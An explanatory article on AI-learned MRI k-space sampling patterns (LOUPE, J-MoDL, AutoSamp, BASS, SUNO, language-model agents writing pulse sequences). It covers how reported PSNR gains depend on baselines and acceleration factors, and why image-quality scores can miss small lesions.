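# From Benchmark Gains to Clinical Use: Validating AI-Designed MRI Sampling Patterns

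## What is an MRI sampling pattern, and what does it mean for AI to design one?

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses magnetic fields and radio waves to make cross-sectional pictures of the body, without the ionising radiation of an X-ray or CT scan. It shows soft tissue such as brain, cartilage and muscle very well. Its main drawback is that it is slow, and a scan session can easily run past 30 minutes. In *fastMRI*, the paper that introduced a large public collection of raw MRI data, Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues (2018) attribute patient discomfort, images blurred by motion and high costs to this slowness.

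An MRI scanner spends much of a scan collecting raw data piece by piece. The sampling pattern is the set of pieces it collects. Scanners have long skipped some pieces, following patterns that physicists designed by hand. Machine learning can now choose the pattern instead.

### k-space and scan time

A receiver coil near the patient picks up a radio signal from a whole slice of the body at once, and the scanner stores the measurements in a grid called k-space. Each point in k-space stands for one spatial frequency, which is a pattern of stripes running across the entire image at a certain angle and spacing. The measured value gives the strength of the stripes and the position of their crests. Adding up all the stripe patterns, a step called the inverse Fourier transform, produces the image. Every pixel therefore depends on every point in k-space.

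The middle of k-space holds the broad stripes and the outer parts hold the fine ones. *k-Space tutorial* (Moratal, Vallés-Luch and colleagues, 2008) shows the effect on a heart scan. The image kept its contrast but lost its contours when only the central region was used, while the outer region alone gave contours and little else. Keeping the central 30 per cent of the lines lost much of the fine detail, but at 80 per cent the loss is usually hard to see. Designers of sampling patterns usually cover the centre densely because each measurement there contributes far more to the image.

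In the most common arrangement, called Cartesian, the scanner measures k-space along the parallel lines of a grid. Non-Cartesian scans follow other paths, such as spirals or spokes through the centre. A Cartesian scanner reads all the points along a line in one go, but moving to the next line (a "phase-encoding step") takes another radio pulse, and the tissue needs time to recover between excitations. If each excitation yields one line, scan time is the interval between excitations multiplied by the number of phase-encoding steps (*Cardiovascular magnetic resonance physics for clinicians*). Faster methods such as turbo spin echo send a series of further pulses after each excitation and read a line after each pulse.

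An MRI scan might have 320 phase-encoding lines and read 16 lines per excitation, with 4 seconds between excitations. Filling k-space then takes 320 / 16 = 20 excitations, or 80 seconds. If the scanner measures only 80 of the lines, it needs 5 excitations and finishes in 20 seconds. The acceleration factor, R, is the full number of measurements divided by the number taken, so here R = 4. Scan time does not always fall by the full factor of R. At R = 8 the scan needs 40 lines, or 2.5 batches of 16, so the scanner would run three excitations and take 12 seconds rather than 10.

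These settings are realistic. The knee scans in the fastMRI collection have a 320 × 320 matrix, four lines per excitation and 2.2 to 3 seconds between excitations, so each scan takes three to four minutes. A clinical knee examination in the collection typically contained five scans. The T2-weighted prostate scans in *FastMRI Prostate* have 25 echoes per excitation and 3.5 to 7.2 seconds between excitations.

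Skipping single points along a line saves almost no time, because the scanner passes over them anyway. To save time, a pattern for an ordinary two-dimensional Cartesian scan therefore has to drop whole lines. In their review *Data- and Physics-driven Deep Learning Based Reconstruction for Fast MRI*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) rule out patterns of scattered dots for 2D scans as impractical, however well they might perform in simulation.

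### What missing lines do to the image

The spacing between neighbouring lines determines the width of the field of view that the data can represent. When Moratal and colleagues doubled the spacing, the field of view halved, and the parts of the body outside it folded over onto the parts inside, an effect called aliasing. With every second line missing, two points half the original field of view apart become indistinguishable in the data, so their signals are added together in the same pixel. With three of every four lines missing, each pixel combines four points. Irregular gaps produce a noise-like haze instead of distinct ghost copies.

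Zbontar and colleagues included both versions in their benchmark. Their masks (the usual word for sampling patterns on a grid) keep the central 8 per cent of lines at R = 4 and the central 4 per cent at R = 8. The other sampled lines are chosen at random for knees and evenly spaced for brains, where even spacing was used because existing scanners can run it easily. With 320 lines at R = 4, a mask keeps about 26 lines in the centre and 54 of the other 294. They simulated the faster scans by deleting lines from complete scans, which is called retrospective undersampling.

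Parallel imaging, which dates from the 1990s, uses several receiver coils to remove aliasing. Each coil is most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. If two points have folded into one pixel, two coils with known and different sensitivities supply the two equations needed to separate them. In theory the speed-up can reach the number of coils (15 in the fastMRI knee scans). In practice the coils' sensitivities overlap, so the equations become nearly redundant and noise grows. This limits the usual clinical speed-up to a factor of two to three, according to Zbontar and colleagues. Guidelines from members of the Society for Pediatric Radiology, *Best practices for pediatric liver MRI*, give two to four.

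Compressed sensing, which followed in 2006, exploits the fact that medical images are simpler than arbitrary collections of pixels. Software searches for the image $m$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert P F m - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Phi(m),$$

where $F$ is the Fourier transform, $P$ keeps only the measured lines, and $y$ is the measured data. The first term ties the image to the measurements. The second penalises complexity, for example frequent changes of brightness between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This works best with irregular patterns, because the penalty can remove a noise-like haze but has no good way to tell a sharp ghost copy from anatomy. With too much weight on the penalty, real texture goes as well.

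Neural networks replace the hand-written penalty with regularities learned from other people's scans. The simplest kind is trained on many pairs of aliased and complete images. It receives an aliased image, made by filling the missing lines with zeros, and outputs a clean one. "Unrolled" networks alternate several times between a step that pulls the image back towards the measured data and a learned step that removes noise and artefacts. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) lists these among the best performers. Whatever a network fills in comes from its training data, so it may be wrong for the patient being scanned.

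### PSNR and SSIM

Researchers usually compare methods by scoring each reconstructed image against a reference from the full scan. The most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\max(v)^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert \hat v - v \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $v$ is the reference, $\hat v$ the reconstruction, $n$ the number of pixels, and MSE the mean squared error. A higher PSNR is better. At 30 dB the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 3 per cent of the brightest value in the reference, and at 40 dB it is 1 per cent.

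For a fixed reference, a gain of $\Delta$ decibels multiplies the mean squared error by $10^{-\Delta/10}$. A gain of 1 dB therefore cuts the error by about 21 per cent, and a gain of 3 dB cuts it by about half.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small patch at a time. A window (7 × 7 pixels in the fastMRI benchmark) slides over both images, and at each position SSIM compares the two patches' average brightness, how much their pixel values vary, and how closely those values rise and fall together. The image's score is the average over all positions, and identical images score 1.

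PSNR and SSIM can rank reconstructions differently. Zbontar and colleagues ran compressed sensing on fat-suppressed knee scans at R = 8, using simulated single-coil data and several values of the penalty weight $\lambda$. PSNR was highest at $\lambda$ = 0.1, where it was 26.5 dB and SSIM was 0.357. Making $\lambda$ a thousand times smaller barely lowered PSNR, to 26.4 dB, but raised SSIM substantially, to 0.417. Both scores also average over the whole image, so losing a lesion of a few pixels barely changes either one.

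### Which part does the AI design?

In the lecture *Joint optimization of learning-based image reconstruction and sampling for MRI*, University of Michigan engineer Fessler (2023) divides medical imaging into five steps: designing the scan, acquiring the data, reconstructing images, processing them, and interpreting them. AI-designed acquisition belongs to the first step, choosing what to measure. Reconstruction comes later and uses the data the scan collected.

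Simulations in the lecture show the two contributions separately for BJORK, a method from Fessler's group that learns non-Cartesian paths. A standard pattern of 32 radial spokes with compressed sensing gave a PSNR of 33.9 dB. Reconstructing the same measurements with a neural network gave 35.0 dB. Keeping compressed sensing but switching to the learned path gave 36.3 dB, and making both changes gave 36.9 dB. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so a single figure for "AI-accelerated MRI" does not show how much each change contributed.

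A company can obtain clearance for an AI network that reconstructs images from a conventional, hand-designed sampling pattern, so clearance does not imply that AI designed the acquisition. In the United States, clearance means that the regulator has found a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If radiologists read the network's images well, that is evidence of how the network performs on that pattern, and it does not apply to a pattern that an algorithm chose. As of November 2023, according to Fessler, all clinical MRI scans used "hand-crafted" sampling patterns.

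People use the phrase "AI-designed acquisition", or something close to it, for four quite different things.

The simplest approach is to learn one pattern from training images and then use it for every patient in a population. Fessler traces the idea of choosing phase-encoding lines from training images back to work by Yue Cao and David Levin in 1993. The best-known modern version is LOUPE, which Bahadir, Dalca and Sabuncu introduced in *Learning-based Optimization of the Under-sampling Pattern in MRI* (2019). They trained a mask and a reconstruction network together, for a set number of measurements. On T1-weighted brain scans (one of the standard MRI contrasts), the reconstructions were more accurate than with any of three hand-designed patterns: uniformly random, evenly spaced, and variable-density, which is denser near the centre. The longer paper, *Deep-learning-based Optimization of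 the Under-sampling Pattern in MRI* (2019), explains that they trained the two together because the best pattern depends on the reconstruction method and vice versa.

For a learned trajectory, the algorithm shapes a continuous curve through k-space that doesn't have to follow a grid. PILOT and BJORK, two well-known methods, both describe the curve with splines (smooth curves determined by a modest number of control values). The scanner moves through k-space by driving magnetic gradient coils, so the maximum gradient strength limits the speed along the curve, and the coils' switching rate limits the acceleration. BJORK's training penalises curves that break either limit. Like a population mask, the curve is normally fixed before the scan, but it places greater demands on the scanner hardware.

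A scan-adaptive pattern is chosen for each patient or scan from data measured early on. *Scan-Adaptive Dynamic MRI Undersampling Using a Dictionary of Efficiently Learned Patterns* (Gautam, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for films of the beating heart. The method computes a good mask for every scan in a training set. For a new patient, the scanner would measure the centre of k-space for the first frame, software would find the training scan that looks most similar at that coarse resolution, and the scanner would use that scan's mask for the rest of the measurements. *KELP* (Dhar, Gautam and Ravishankar, 2025) replaces the search with a network that predicts a mask in one pass. *Learning Where and How Much to Sample* (2026) varies the mask with the patient, the contrast and the acceleration factor, and also coordinates the choice of lines between neighbouring slices.

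It is not clear how much adapting the pattern to each patient contributes. In *Disentangling Policy Design in Task-Driven MRI Acquisition*, Puglisi, Jaubert and colleagues (2026) trained algorithms that pick measurements one after another so that a classifier can detect meniscus tears, joint effusions or brain abnormalities. Some versions received the data already measured from the patient. Another received only the step number, so it could learn only one sequence for all patients. In simulated scans, the versions with patient data had no consistent advantage. This result comes from classifiers on small 128 × 128 images and may not apply to patterns designed to produce good images, but it does mean that a fair test of a scan-adaptive method should compare it with a learned fixed pattern.

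Sequence code written by language-model agents is the newest of the four and the least like the others. A pulse sequence is the program of radio pulses and gradients that runs a scan, and the sampling pattern is only one result of it. In *Agentic MR method development and MR autoresearch*, Zaiss, Weinmüller and colleagues (2026) gave language models MRI-specific instructions, a simulator and automatic physics checks, and had them write and repair such programs. They then had agents compete on a real 3-tesla scanner, with one healthy volunteer, to match an 86-second brain scan, and scored them on both speed and closeness to that target. The winning sequence took 37 seconds, with a mean absolute error of about 0.119. Repeating the 86-second scan gave an error of about 0.1, so the fast version came close to the practical limit. However, the agents could change the reconstruction as well as the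 acquisition. Zaiss and colleagues also warn that a low error does not guarantee an image a clinician would prefer.

In a similar project at Stanford, *A closed-loop agentic research environment for MRI development within Siemens IDEA platform* (Huo, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote code in the manufacturer's own programming environment for an investigational 7-tesla scanner. Researchers supplied the physical ideas and chose between designs, and the agents did the implementation and debugging. After about 12 hours, this produced a calibration scan that takes 3 seconds, compared with 2.5 minutes for the existing method. *MRFoundry* (Wang, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 24 types of MRI research task. The agents passed every automatic check in 67.5 per cent of runs, and in 78.3 per cent when given a package of written MRI guidance. One agent also built a radial sequence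 as a demonstration, but Wang and colleagues note that passing the checks does not show that the sequence complies with the limits on tissue heating and nerve stimulation or is ready for a scanner.

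## How are sampling patterns learned, and how large are the reported gains?

There are about 10^77 ways to pick 80 lines out of 320, too many for any computer to try. Testing even one is slow, because it means reconstructing a whole set of training images and measuring the error. Methods for learning a pattern differ mainly in how they get around these two problems. Their reported gains range from less than 0.1 dB to more than 14 dB, and much of that spread comes from the choice of baseline pattern.

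### LOUPE, step by step

LOUPE, the 2019 method that trains a mask and a reconstruction network together, doesn't search through masks directly. It gives every location $i$ in k-space a probability $p_i$ and adjusts the probabilities. Training uses complete scans, and each training step goes like this:

1. The software draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every location. If $u_i \le p_i$ it keeps the data there, and otherwise it sets them to zero. This amounts to a random mask $M$ of ones and zeros.
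2. An inverse Fourier transform turns the remaining data into an aliased image.
3. A reconstruction network (a U-Net, a common type of image-to-image network) outputs a cleaned-up image.
4. The software compares this with the image from the complete scan, then changes both the network's weights and the probabilities in the direction that lowers the squared error.

The joint objective is

$$\min_{p,\,\theta}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\,\bigl\lVert G_\theta\bigl(F^{H} M F x_j\bigr) - x_j \bigr\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \frac{1}{R},$$

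where $x_j$ is one of $n$ training images, $F$ is the Fourier transform and $F^H$ its inverse, $G_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $d$ is the number of k-space locations. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random masks. The constraint is the sampling budget: for R = 4, the probabilities must average 0.25.

Step 4 runs into a problem with step 1. Gradient descent needs to know how the error would change if $p_i$ were slightly larger, but a tiny change in $p_i$ almost never flips a location from 0 to 1, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. LOUPE gets around this by replacing the hard threshold with a steep S-shaped curve:

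$$\tilde M_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-200\,(p_i - u_i)}}.$$

If $p_i$ is 0.30, a draw of 0.25 gives 0.99995, which is practically 1, while a draw of 0.295 gives 0.73. Training uses draws this close to $p_i$ to determine which way to move it.

Updating the probabilities can move their average away from the sampling budget, so the software rescales them after each update. If they average 0.5 and the target is 0.25, it halves them all. If the average is too low, it shrinks the values $1 - p_i$ instead, which stops any probability from going above 1. At the end, the user draws one binary mask from the probabilities and retrains the network on it, because the network was previously trained on data with slightly fractional masks.

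For the experiments in *Deep-learning-based Optimization of the Under-sampling Pattern in MRI*, the LOUPE team trained on 100 knee volumes from the fastMRI collection and tested on ten, using simulated single-coil data. These are the average PSNRs at R = 4, in dB, with a U-Net that they retrained for each mask:

| Mask | Without fat suppression (6 volumes) | With fat suppression (4 volumes) |
|---|---|---|
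| Uniformly random points | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| Variable-density points | 38.8 | 32.7 |
| Points with the strongest average signal | 39.1 | 32.8 |
| LOUPE, points | 40.7 | 33.2 |
| Evenly spaced lines | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| LOUPE, lines | 38.5 | 32.4 |

On the scans without fat suppression, LOUPE gains 13.8 dB over uniformly random points but only 1.9 dB over variable-density points. On the noisier fat-suppressed scans, it gains 0.4 dB over variable-density points. Uniformly random sampling is a very weak baseline because it skips three quarters of the centre of k-space. The strongest-signal mask is much better and takes almost no work to make. It keeps the k-space locations with the highest average signal strength over the training scans.

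For an ordinary 2D scan, the relevant comparison is between line masks, because scattered points save time only in 3D scans. A 3D scan has two phase-encoding directions, so each dot in the mask stands for one line running through the page. LOUPE's line mask beat evenly spaced lines by 14.4 dB, but evenly spaced lines and a single coil are close to the worst possible combination, because the lines produce sharp ghost copies and there is no second coil to help separate them. The team did not test a variable-density line mask itself. It quotes a U-Net result of 34.0 dB for such a mask from the fastMRI benchmark, which would cut the gain to about 4.5 dB, although the benchmark used different training and test scans.

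LOUPE's advantage also depends on the reconstruction method. With a compressed-sensing method that penalises changes in brightness, the strongest-signal mask scored 28.5 dB at R = 4, compared with 27.1 dB for LOUPE's scattered-point mask. LOUPE had fitted its mask to a U-Net, and the benefit did not extend to this method, though it did extend to two other non-neural methods in the same study.

### Learning a pattern without a neural network

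Researchers can also fit a mask to compressed sensing itself. Sherry, Benning and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Sampling Pattern for MRI*, gave every k-space location a weight $w_k$ between 0 and 1 and solved

$$\min_{w,\,\lambda}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\lVert \hat x_j(w,\lambda) - x_j \bigr\rVert_2^2 + \beta \sum_k \bigl[\,w_k + w_k(1-w_k)\,\bigr],$$

where $\hat x_j(w,\lambda)$ is the compressed-sensing reconstruction of training image $j$ from the weighted data, and $\lambda$ is the weight on its complexity penalty. This is bilevel learning: one optimisation problem (reconstructing the image) sits inside another (choosing the pattern).

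The first part of the last term penalizes each measurement. The second part is zero when $w_k$ is 0 or 1 and largest at one half, so it pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. The user sets the penalty strength $\beta$, which determines the number of measurements, instead of fixing that number in advance.

The method works with very little data because its reconstruction has only one parameter to learn. Seven training pairs were enough for good results on similar brain images. One learned pattern, which sampled 35 per cent of k-space (R of about 2.9), reached a mean SSIM of 0.914. The drawback is computing time, because every step of the outer problem requires a full compressed-sensing reconstruction of every training image, whereas a trained network reconstructs an image in a single pass.

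### Density and spacing

LOUPE draws each location independently of its neighbours, so it learns how densely to sample each region of k-space but not how far apart the samples should be. If ten neighbouring locations each have a 0.25 probability of being sampled, independent draws will leave all ten empty about 6 per cent of the time, and other draws will put several samples side by side.

This matters with multiple coils because each coil's sensitivity varies smoothly across the body. That mixes neighbouring k-space points, so two adjacent samples partly repeat each other, while a wide gap is hard to fill. Hand-designed Poisson-disc patterns deal with this by enforcing a minimum distance between samples, usually with a denser centre. *J-MoDL* (Aggarwal and Jacob, 2019) and *Alternating Learning Approach for Variational Networks and Undersampling Pattern in Parallel MRI* (Zibetti, Knoll and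 Regatte, 2021) both raised this objection to LOUPE.

Zibetti and colleagues also retrained a variational network (a type of unrolled network) on one mask drawn from LOUPE's probabilities and, separately, on one Poisson-disc mask. The Poisson-disc version had the lower error. In an example brain image at R = 20, its root-mean-square error was 0.70, compared with 0.77 for LOUPE.

The original LOUPE experiments used single-coil data, where spacing should matter less. In *AutoSamp*, Alkan, Mardani and colleagues (2023) saw this difference when they learned patterns for both single-coil and multi-coil data. The multi-coil patterns were much more evenly spaced than the single-coil ones, which looked like random variable-density patterns.

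### Moving the samples continuously

J-MoDL treats each sampling position in k-space as a continuous variable instead of using a mask. A scan would measure $b(k) = \sum_n x_n e^{-ikn}$ at position $k$. This function is differentiable everywhere, so J-MoDL does not need a relaxation like LOUPE's.

Aggarwal and Jacob found that training failed to converge when every sample in a two-dimensional pattern could move freely. They restricted the pattern to the crossings of a set of rows and a set of columns. With $h$ columns and $v$ rows, this cuts the number of positions to learn from $hv$ to $h + v$, but it rules out most patterns.

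One of their experiments, on single-coil knee data at R = 4 with 100 test subjects, splits the gain into parts. They first trained an unrolled network, MoDL, on many random variable-density patterns. Optimising the sampling positions with that network frozen raised PSNR by about 1.8 dB, and training the positions and network together raised it by 3.1 dB. Part of the extra 1.3 dB probably comes from the network specialising in a single pattern, which it could also do for a hand-designed pattern.

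They reported a larger gain on multi-coil knee data, about 7 dB at R = 4 (from 34.2 to 41.3 dB). However, the test set was 80 slices from two people, and the baseline was a single pseudo-random pattern. If that pattern was a poor draw, the comparison would overstate the gain. At R = 6, the same comparison gave a gain of 3.5 dB.

AutoSamp goes further and lets each sample move freely in two dimensions. It is designed for 3D scans, where each sample is the position of a straight line, so gradient limits are less of a concern than they are for free curves. Alkan and colleagues trained it on 3D multi-coil knee scans from 14 of the 19 people in the dataset. Their main baseline is a variable-density Poisson-disc pattern, with an unrolled network retrained for it.

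| R | Poisson-disc, network (dB) | AutoSamp, network (dB) | Gain with network (dB) | Gain with compressed sensing (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.75 | 44.24 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 33.94 | 35.95 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 33.13 | 33.87 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 32.33 | 33.03 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

(The abstract gives 4.4 dB at R = 5 and assigns the last 0.7 dB to R = 25, but the experiments stop at R = 20.)

The gain is large when the scan still measures a lot, and small at the high accelerations where a better pattern is most needed. Alkan and colleagues attribute this to having more freedom to place samples at lower acceleration, since there are four times as many to arrange at R = 5 as at R = 20. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without its acceleration factor, R.

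The learned positions fall between grid points. Rounding each to the nearest grid point makes the sequence easier to program, but at R = 10 it lowered PSNR by 0.8 dB, about 40 per cent of the gain over Poisson-disc. At R = 15 and R = 20 it made almost no difference.

AutoSamp's patterns also change with the training data, differing between brain and knee scans and between coil sensitivities. With more noise, the samples move towards the centre of k-space, because noise obscures the weaker signal further out. Aggarwal and Jacob saw the same with J-MoDL. A pattern that fits its training conditions this closely may lose some of its advantage on another scanner.

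### Choosing a subset by trial and error

Bias-accelerated subset selection (BASS) keeps the mask binary and doesn't use gradients for it at all. Zibetti and colleagues combined it with a variational network in a loop:

1. Reconstruct the training images with the current mask and network, and work out where in k-space the errors are.
2. Swap a batch of samples. The algorithm adds unmeasured points where the error is large and removes measured points where the error is large relative to the signal, with some randomness in both choices.
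3. Keep the new mask if the total error has not gone up. Otherwise go back to the old one and try a batch half the size, starting from 1,024 points and ending at one.
4. Train the network briefly on the new mask, and keep the new weights only if the error falls.

Since BASS evaluates whole masks, it can learn spacing as well as density. On 60 brain images and 60 knee images, with R between 2 and 20, it lowered the root-mean-square error by an average of 14.9 to 51.2 per cent (1.4 to 6.2 dB) compared with the alternatives. However, the alternatives included a network that had not been trained on the specific pattern being tested. Compared with Poisson-disc with a retrained network, the example images show a gain of about 2.1 dB for the brain (at R = 20) and 0.7 dB for the knee.

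Zibetti and colleagues also started BASS from three different masks at R = 15: one with only the centre filled, one Poisson-disc, and one Poisson-disc with a denser centre. All three runs ended with the same test error. Aggarwal and Jacob ran a similar check on J-MoDL and got different patterns with nearly equal error. Many patterns seem to be about equally good, and the exact position of each sample seems to matter less than a sensible density and spacing. If so, a carefully tuned hand-designed pattern should get fairly close to a learned one.

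### Patterns chosen for each scan

In *Scan-Adaptive MRI Undersampling Using Neighbor-based Optimization (SUNO)*, Gautam, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a method for still images that is similar to their later method for heart films. The SUNO method does most of its computation before a new patient is scanned. For each training slice, the algorithm starts with an initial mask and moves its lines one at a time. It tries each line in every free position, reconstructs the image each time, and keeps the position with the lowest error.

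On the fastMRI knee data at R = 4, a mask has 92 lines, 30 of which always stay in the centre. The search tries each of the other 62 in about 276 free positions, so one pass takes roughly 17,000 reconstructions per slice. The search is far too slow to run while a patient waits, and it needs the complete scan, which a new patient doesn't have. SUNO therefore reuses the mask of a similar training slice, as the heart-film method does. AdaSamp, another scan-adaptive method, uses a scout image (a quick preliminary scan) instead of the central lines.

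SUNO's evaluation is one of the fairer ones because Gautam and colleagues retrained the reconstruction networks for every mask and included both hand-designed and learned fixed masks. They adapted every mask to line sampling and gave each the same number of central lines. The PSNRs below, in dB, are for VarNet, an unrolled network, on multi-coil fastMRI data. SeqMRI is an older scan-adaptive method that chooses lines in four rounds, based on the data from earlier rounds.

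| Mask | Type | Knee, R = 4 | Knee, R = 8 | Brain, R = 4 | Brain, R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | Hand-designed | 31.56 | 27.86 | 32.20 | 28.92 |
| Poisson-disc | Hand-designed | 31.25 | 29.31 | 32.58 | 27.18 |
| LOUPE | Learned, fixed | 32.00 | 29.51 | 33.40 | 29.24 |
| BASS | Learned, fixed | 32.48 | 29.99 | 33.35 | 29.15 |
| SeqMRI | Scan-adaptive | 31.58 | 28.90 | 33.01 | 28.91 |
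| SUNO | Scan-adaptive | 32.55 | 29.57 | 33.51 | 29.51 |

On knees at R = 8, the fixed BASS mask beat SUNO by 0.4 dB. At R = 4, SUNO beat BASS by 0.07 dB, which is a reduction in mean squared error of less than 2 per cent. That comparison used 104 test slices, and slices from the same knee resemble each other. On brains, SUNO beat the best learned fixed mask by 0.1 dB at R = 4 and 0.3 dB at R = 8. BASS also beat SUNO on knees at R = 8 with MoDL as the reconstruction network, but SUNO did better with a third reconstruction method that trains on each scan separately.

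On knee scans at R = 8, SeqMRI had a lower PSNR than the hand-designed Poisson-disc mask with all three reconstruction methods. Its SSIM was slightly higher each time, possibly because Gautam and colleagues trained it to maximise SSIM.

Gautam and colleagues estimated how much a better mask predictor could gain by optimising masks directly on the test slices, using the complete scans, which is impossible in practice. With MoDL on knees, these "oracle" masks scored 31.87 dB at R = 4, compared with 31.67 dB for BASS, so a perfect predictor of such masks would gain only 0.2 dB over a fixed pattern. At R = 8 the oracle scored 29.60 dB and BASS 28.99 dB, a larger gain of about 0.6 dB. These gains aren't a strict upper limit, because the search moves one line at a time and the network stayed fixed. Still, they fit with the classification experiments of Puglisi and colleagues, in which access to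 the patient's data gave no consistent advantage.

*Learning Where and How Much to Sample* (November 2026) describes a volume-adaptive method that varies how many lines each slice gets to improve results. The scanner would first measure the 15 central lines of every slice. A network then processes the whole volume and splits the remaining budget between slices, so a slice with complicated anatomy can get more lines than a simple one. A second network scores the possible lines in each slice, and a third adjusts the scores based on the lines provisionally chosen for neighbouring slices. The software picks the top-scoring lines until the budget runs out.

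On fastMRI knees without fat suppression, this gave 41.16 dB at R = 4, compared with 40.85 dB for PromptMR+, a strong reconstruction network that does not choose its own mask. At R = 8 the gain was 0.76 dB. On fat-suppressed knees the gains were 0.15 dB at R = 4 and 0.47 dB at R = 8. But the new method also uses a new reconstruction network, and the PromptMR+ figures come from that network's original paper, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the sampling.

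Patterns with an equal budget of lines may also not take the same time to scan. In an ordinary multi-slice scan, the scanner cycles through all the slices in each repetition, so the slice with the most lines tends to determine how long the scan takes. Moving lines from one slice to another could therefore make the scan longer, unless the sequence changes the order in which it visits the slices.

### Patterns for a diagnosis, and patterns from agents

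All of these methods minimise some difference between the reconstructed image and a reference. The LOUPE team acknowledged in *Deep-learning-based Optimization of the Under-sampling Pattern in MRI* that such a measure could miss clinically important details, and suggested training with a loss that emphasises them. The smallest change is to weight errors in some parts of the image more heavily, and Zibetti and colleagues note that their formulation allows this. Sherry and colleagues point out that their formulation could reward accurate edges.

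Task-driven sampling goes all the way and removes the image from the objective. In its simplest form it solves

$$\min_{M,\,\phi}\ \sum_j \ell\bigl(c_\phi(M F x_j),\, y_j\bigr),$$

where $y_j$ is the diagnosis for scan $j$, $c_\phi$ is a classifier that works from the measured data, and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers. The 2026 study by Puglisi and colleagues is of this kind. The approach makes sense if the scan has one narrow purpose, because data that don't affect the answer are a waste of time. The drawback is that training a pattern to detect meniscus tears gives no weight to the data that would reveal a bone tumour, and the radiologist may have no usable image in which to notice one. A task-driven pattern needs a different baseline as well. PSNR is beside the point, and the relevant comparison is with the best fixed pattern for the same task, with its own retrained classifier.

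BASS only needs a way to tell which of two masks is better, so in principle it could minimise a measure that has no gradient, such as the number of missed lesions.

Agent4MR, a language-model agent system from Zaiss and colleagues, searches without gradients by rewriting the code of the whole sequence and scoring the result. Its brain scan was 2.3 times as fast as the original, but that ratio depends on how good the original was. The same is true of the calibration scan that agents shortened 50-fold inside Siemens' development platform. The researchers supplied the physical ideas for that scan, so the gain is a poor measure of what the agents contributed.

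### How much depends on the baseline?

SUNO's measured gain depends on which hand-designed pattern is the baseline. On brains at R = 8, SUNO beat Poisson-disc by 2.3 dB but evenly spaced lines by only 0.6 dB. On knees at R = 8, it beat Poisson-disc by only 0.3 dB but evenly spaced lines by 1.7 dB. Choosing the weaker baseline at R = 8 therefore adds roughly 1.5 dB to the apparent gain. Against the better hand-designed pattern in each setting, SUNO gained between 0.3 and 1.0 dB.

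Even a good type of pattern can be a weak baseline if it is poorly tuned. The Poisson-disc patterns in the AutoSamp study have a parameter that controls how quickly the samples thin out away from the centre. Alkan and colleagues set it to reach the target R, not to give the best images. Their learned patterns thin out much more slowly, so a flatter Poisson-disc pattern might recover some of the 4.5 dB gain at R = 5, though probably not all of it. The LOUPE team tuned its variable-density mask to make aliasing as noise-like as possible, which is a compressed-sensing criterion, but then used the mask with a U-Net.

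Aggarwal and Jacob mention the obvious remedy of trying several variable-density patterns and keeping the best, but they expected it to take too long because each candidate needs its own trained network. Although the training time is a real obstacle, a learned method searches thousands of patterns, so comparing it with one hand-designed pattern chosen without testing alternatives mostly measures the value of searching at all.

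Rival learned methods are also hard to compare, because each team usually has to adapt the others' code. Alkan and colleagues built a variant of J-MoDL with their own unrolled network, and it did worse than Poisson-disc at all four acceleration factors, by 4.1 dB at R = 5. With compressed sensing, the same variant's patterns beat Poisson-disc at R = 10, 15 and 20, and also beat AutoSamp at R = 20. LOUPE did worse than Poisson-disc in tests by Zibetti and colleagues, but better in tests by Gautam and colleagues. This may be partly because Zibetti and colleagues sampled scattered points, where spacing matters in two directions, while Gautam and colleagues sampled lines. But Gautam and colleagues had also changed LOUPE's training so that the network received truly binary masks, and the masks it learned were distributed differently from those of the original LOUPE.

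## Why can a better image-quality score miss a diagnostic error?

A learned pattern often gains less than 1 dB of PSNR over a good hand-designed one. Losing a small lesion completely can lower PSNR by far less than that.

### What a lost lesion costs in decibels

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a systematic review of 263 studies, worked out the cost. They divide the brain into the lesion, which takes up a fraction $f$ of the volume, and everything else. The overall error is a weighted average of the two parts:

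$$\mathrm{MSE} = f\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{lesion}} + (1-f)\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{rest}}.$$

Let $r$ be the ratio of the error in the lesion to the error elsewhere. If a network reconstructs the lesion as accurately as everything else, $r = 1$ and the overall error equals $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{rest}}$. If it erases the lesion, $r$ is large and the overall error grows by a factor of $1 + f(r-1)$. PSNR therefore falls by

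$$10 \log_{10}\bigl(1 + f(r-1)\bigr)\ \text{dB}.$$

The main example is a lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain, with a volume of 100 mm³. A sphere of that volume is 5.8 mm across, large enough to show up on one or two slices of a clinical scan. In a brain of 1.4 litres, $f$ is 100 / 1,400,000, or about 0.00007. If the root-mean-square error in the lesion is ten times that elsewhere, $r = 100$, so $f(r-1)$ is 0.007 and PSNR falls by about 0.03 dB. Making the error 0.35 per cent larger everywhere in the brain would lower PSNR by the same amount. With the same $r$, a 500 mm³ infarct lowers PSNR by about 0.15 dB, and a 5 mm³ microhaemorrhage (a tiny old bleed) lowers it by less than 0.002 dB.

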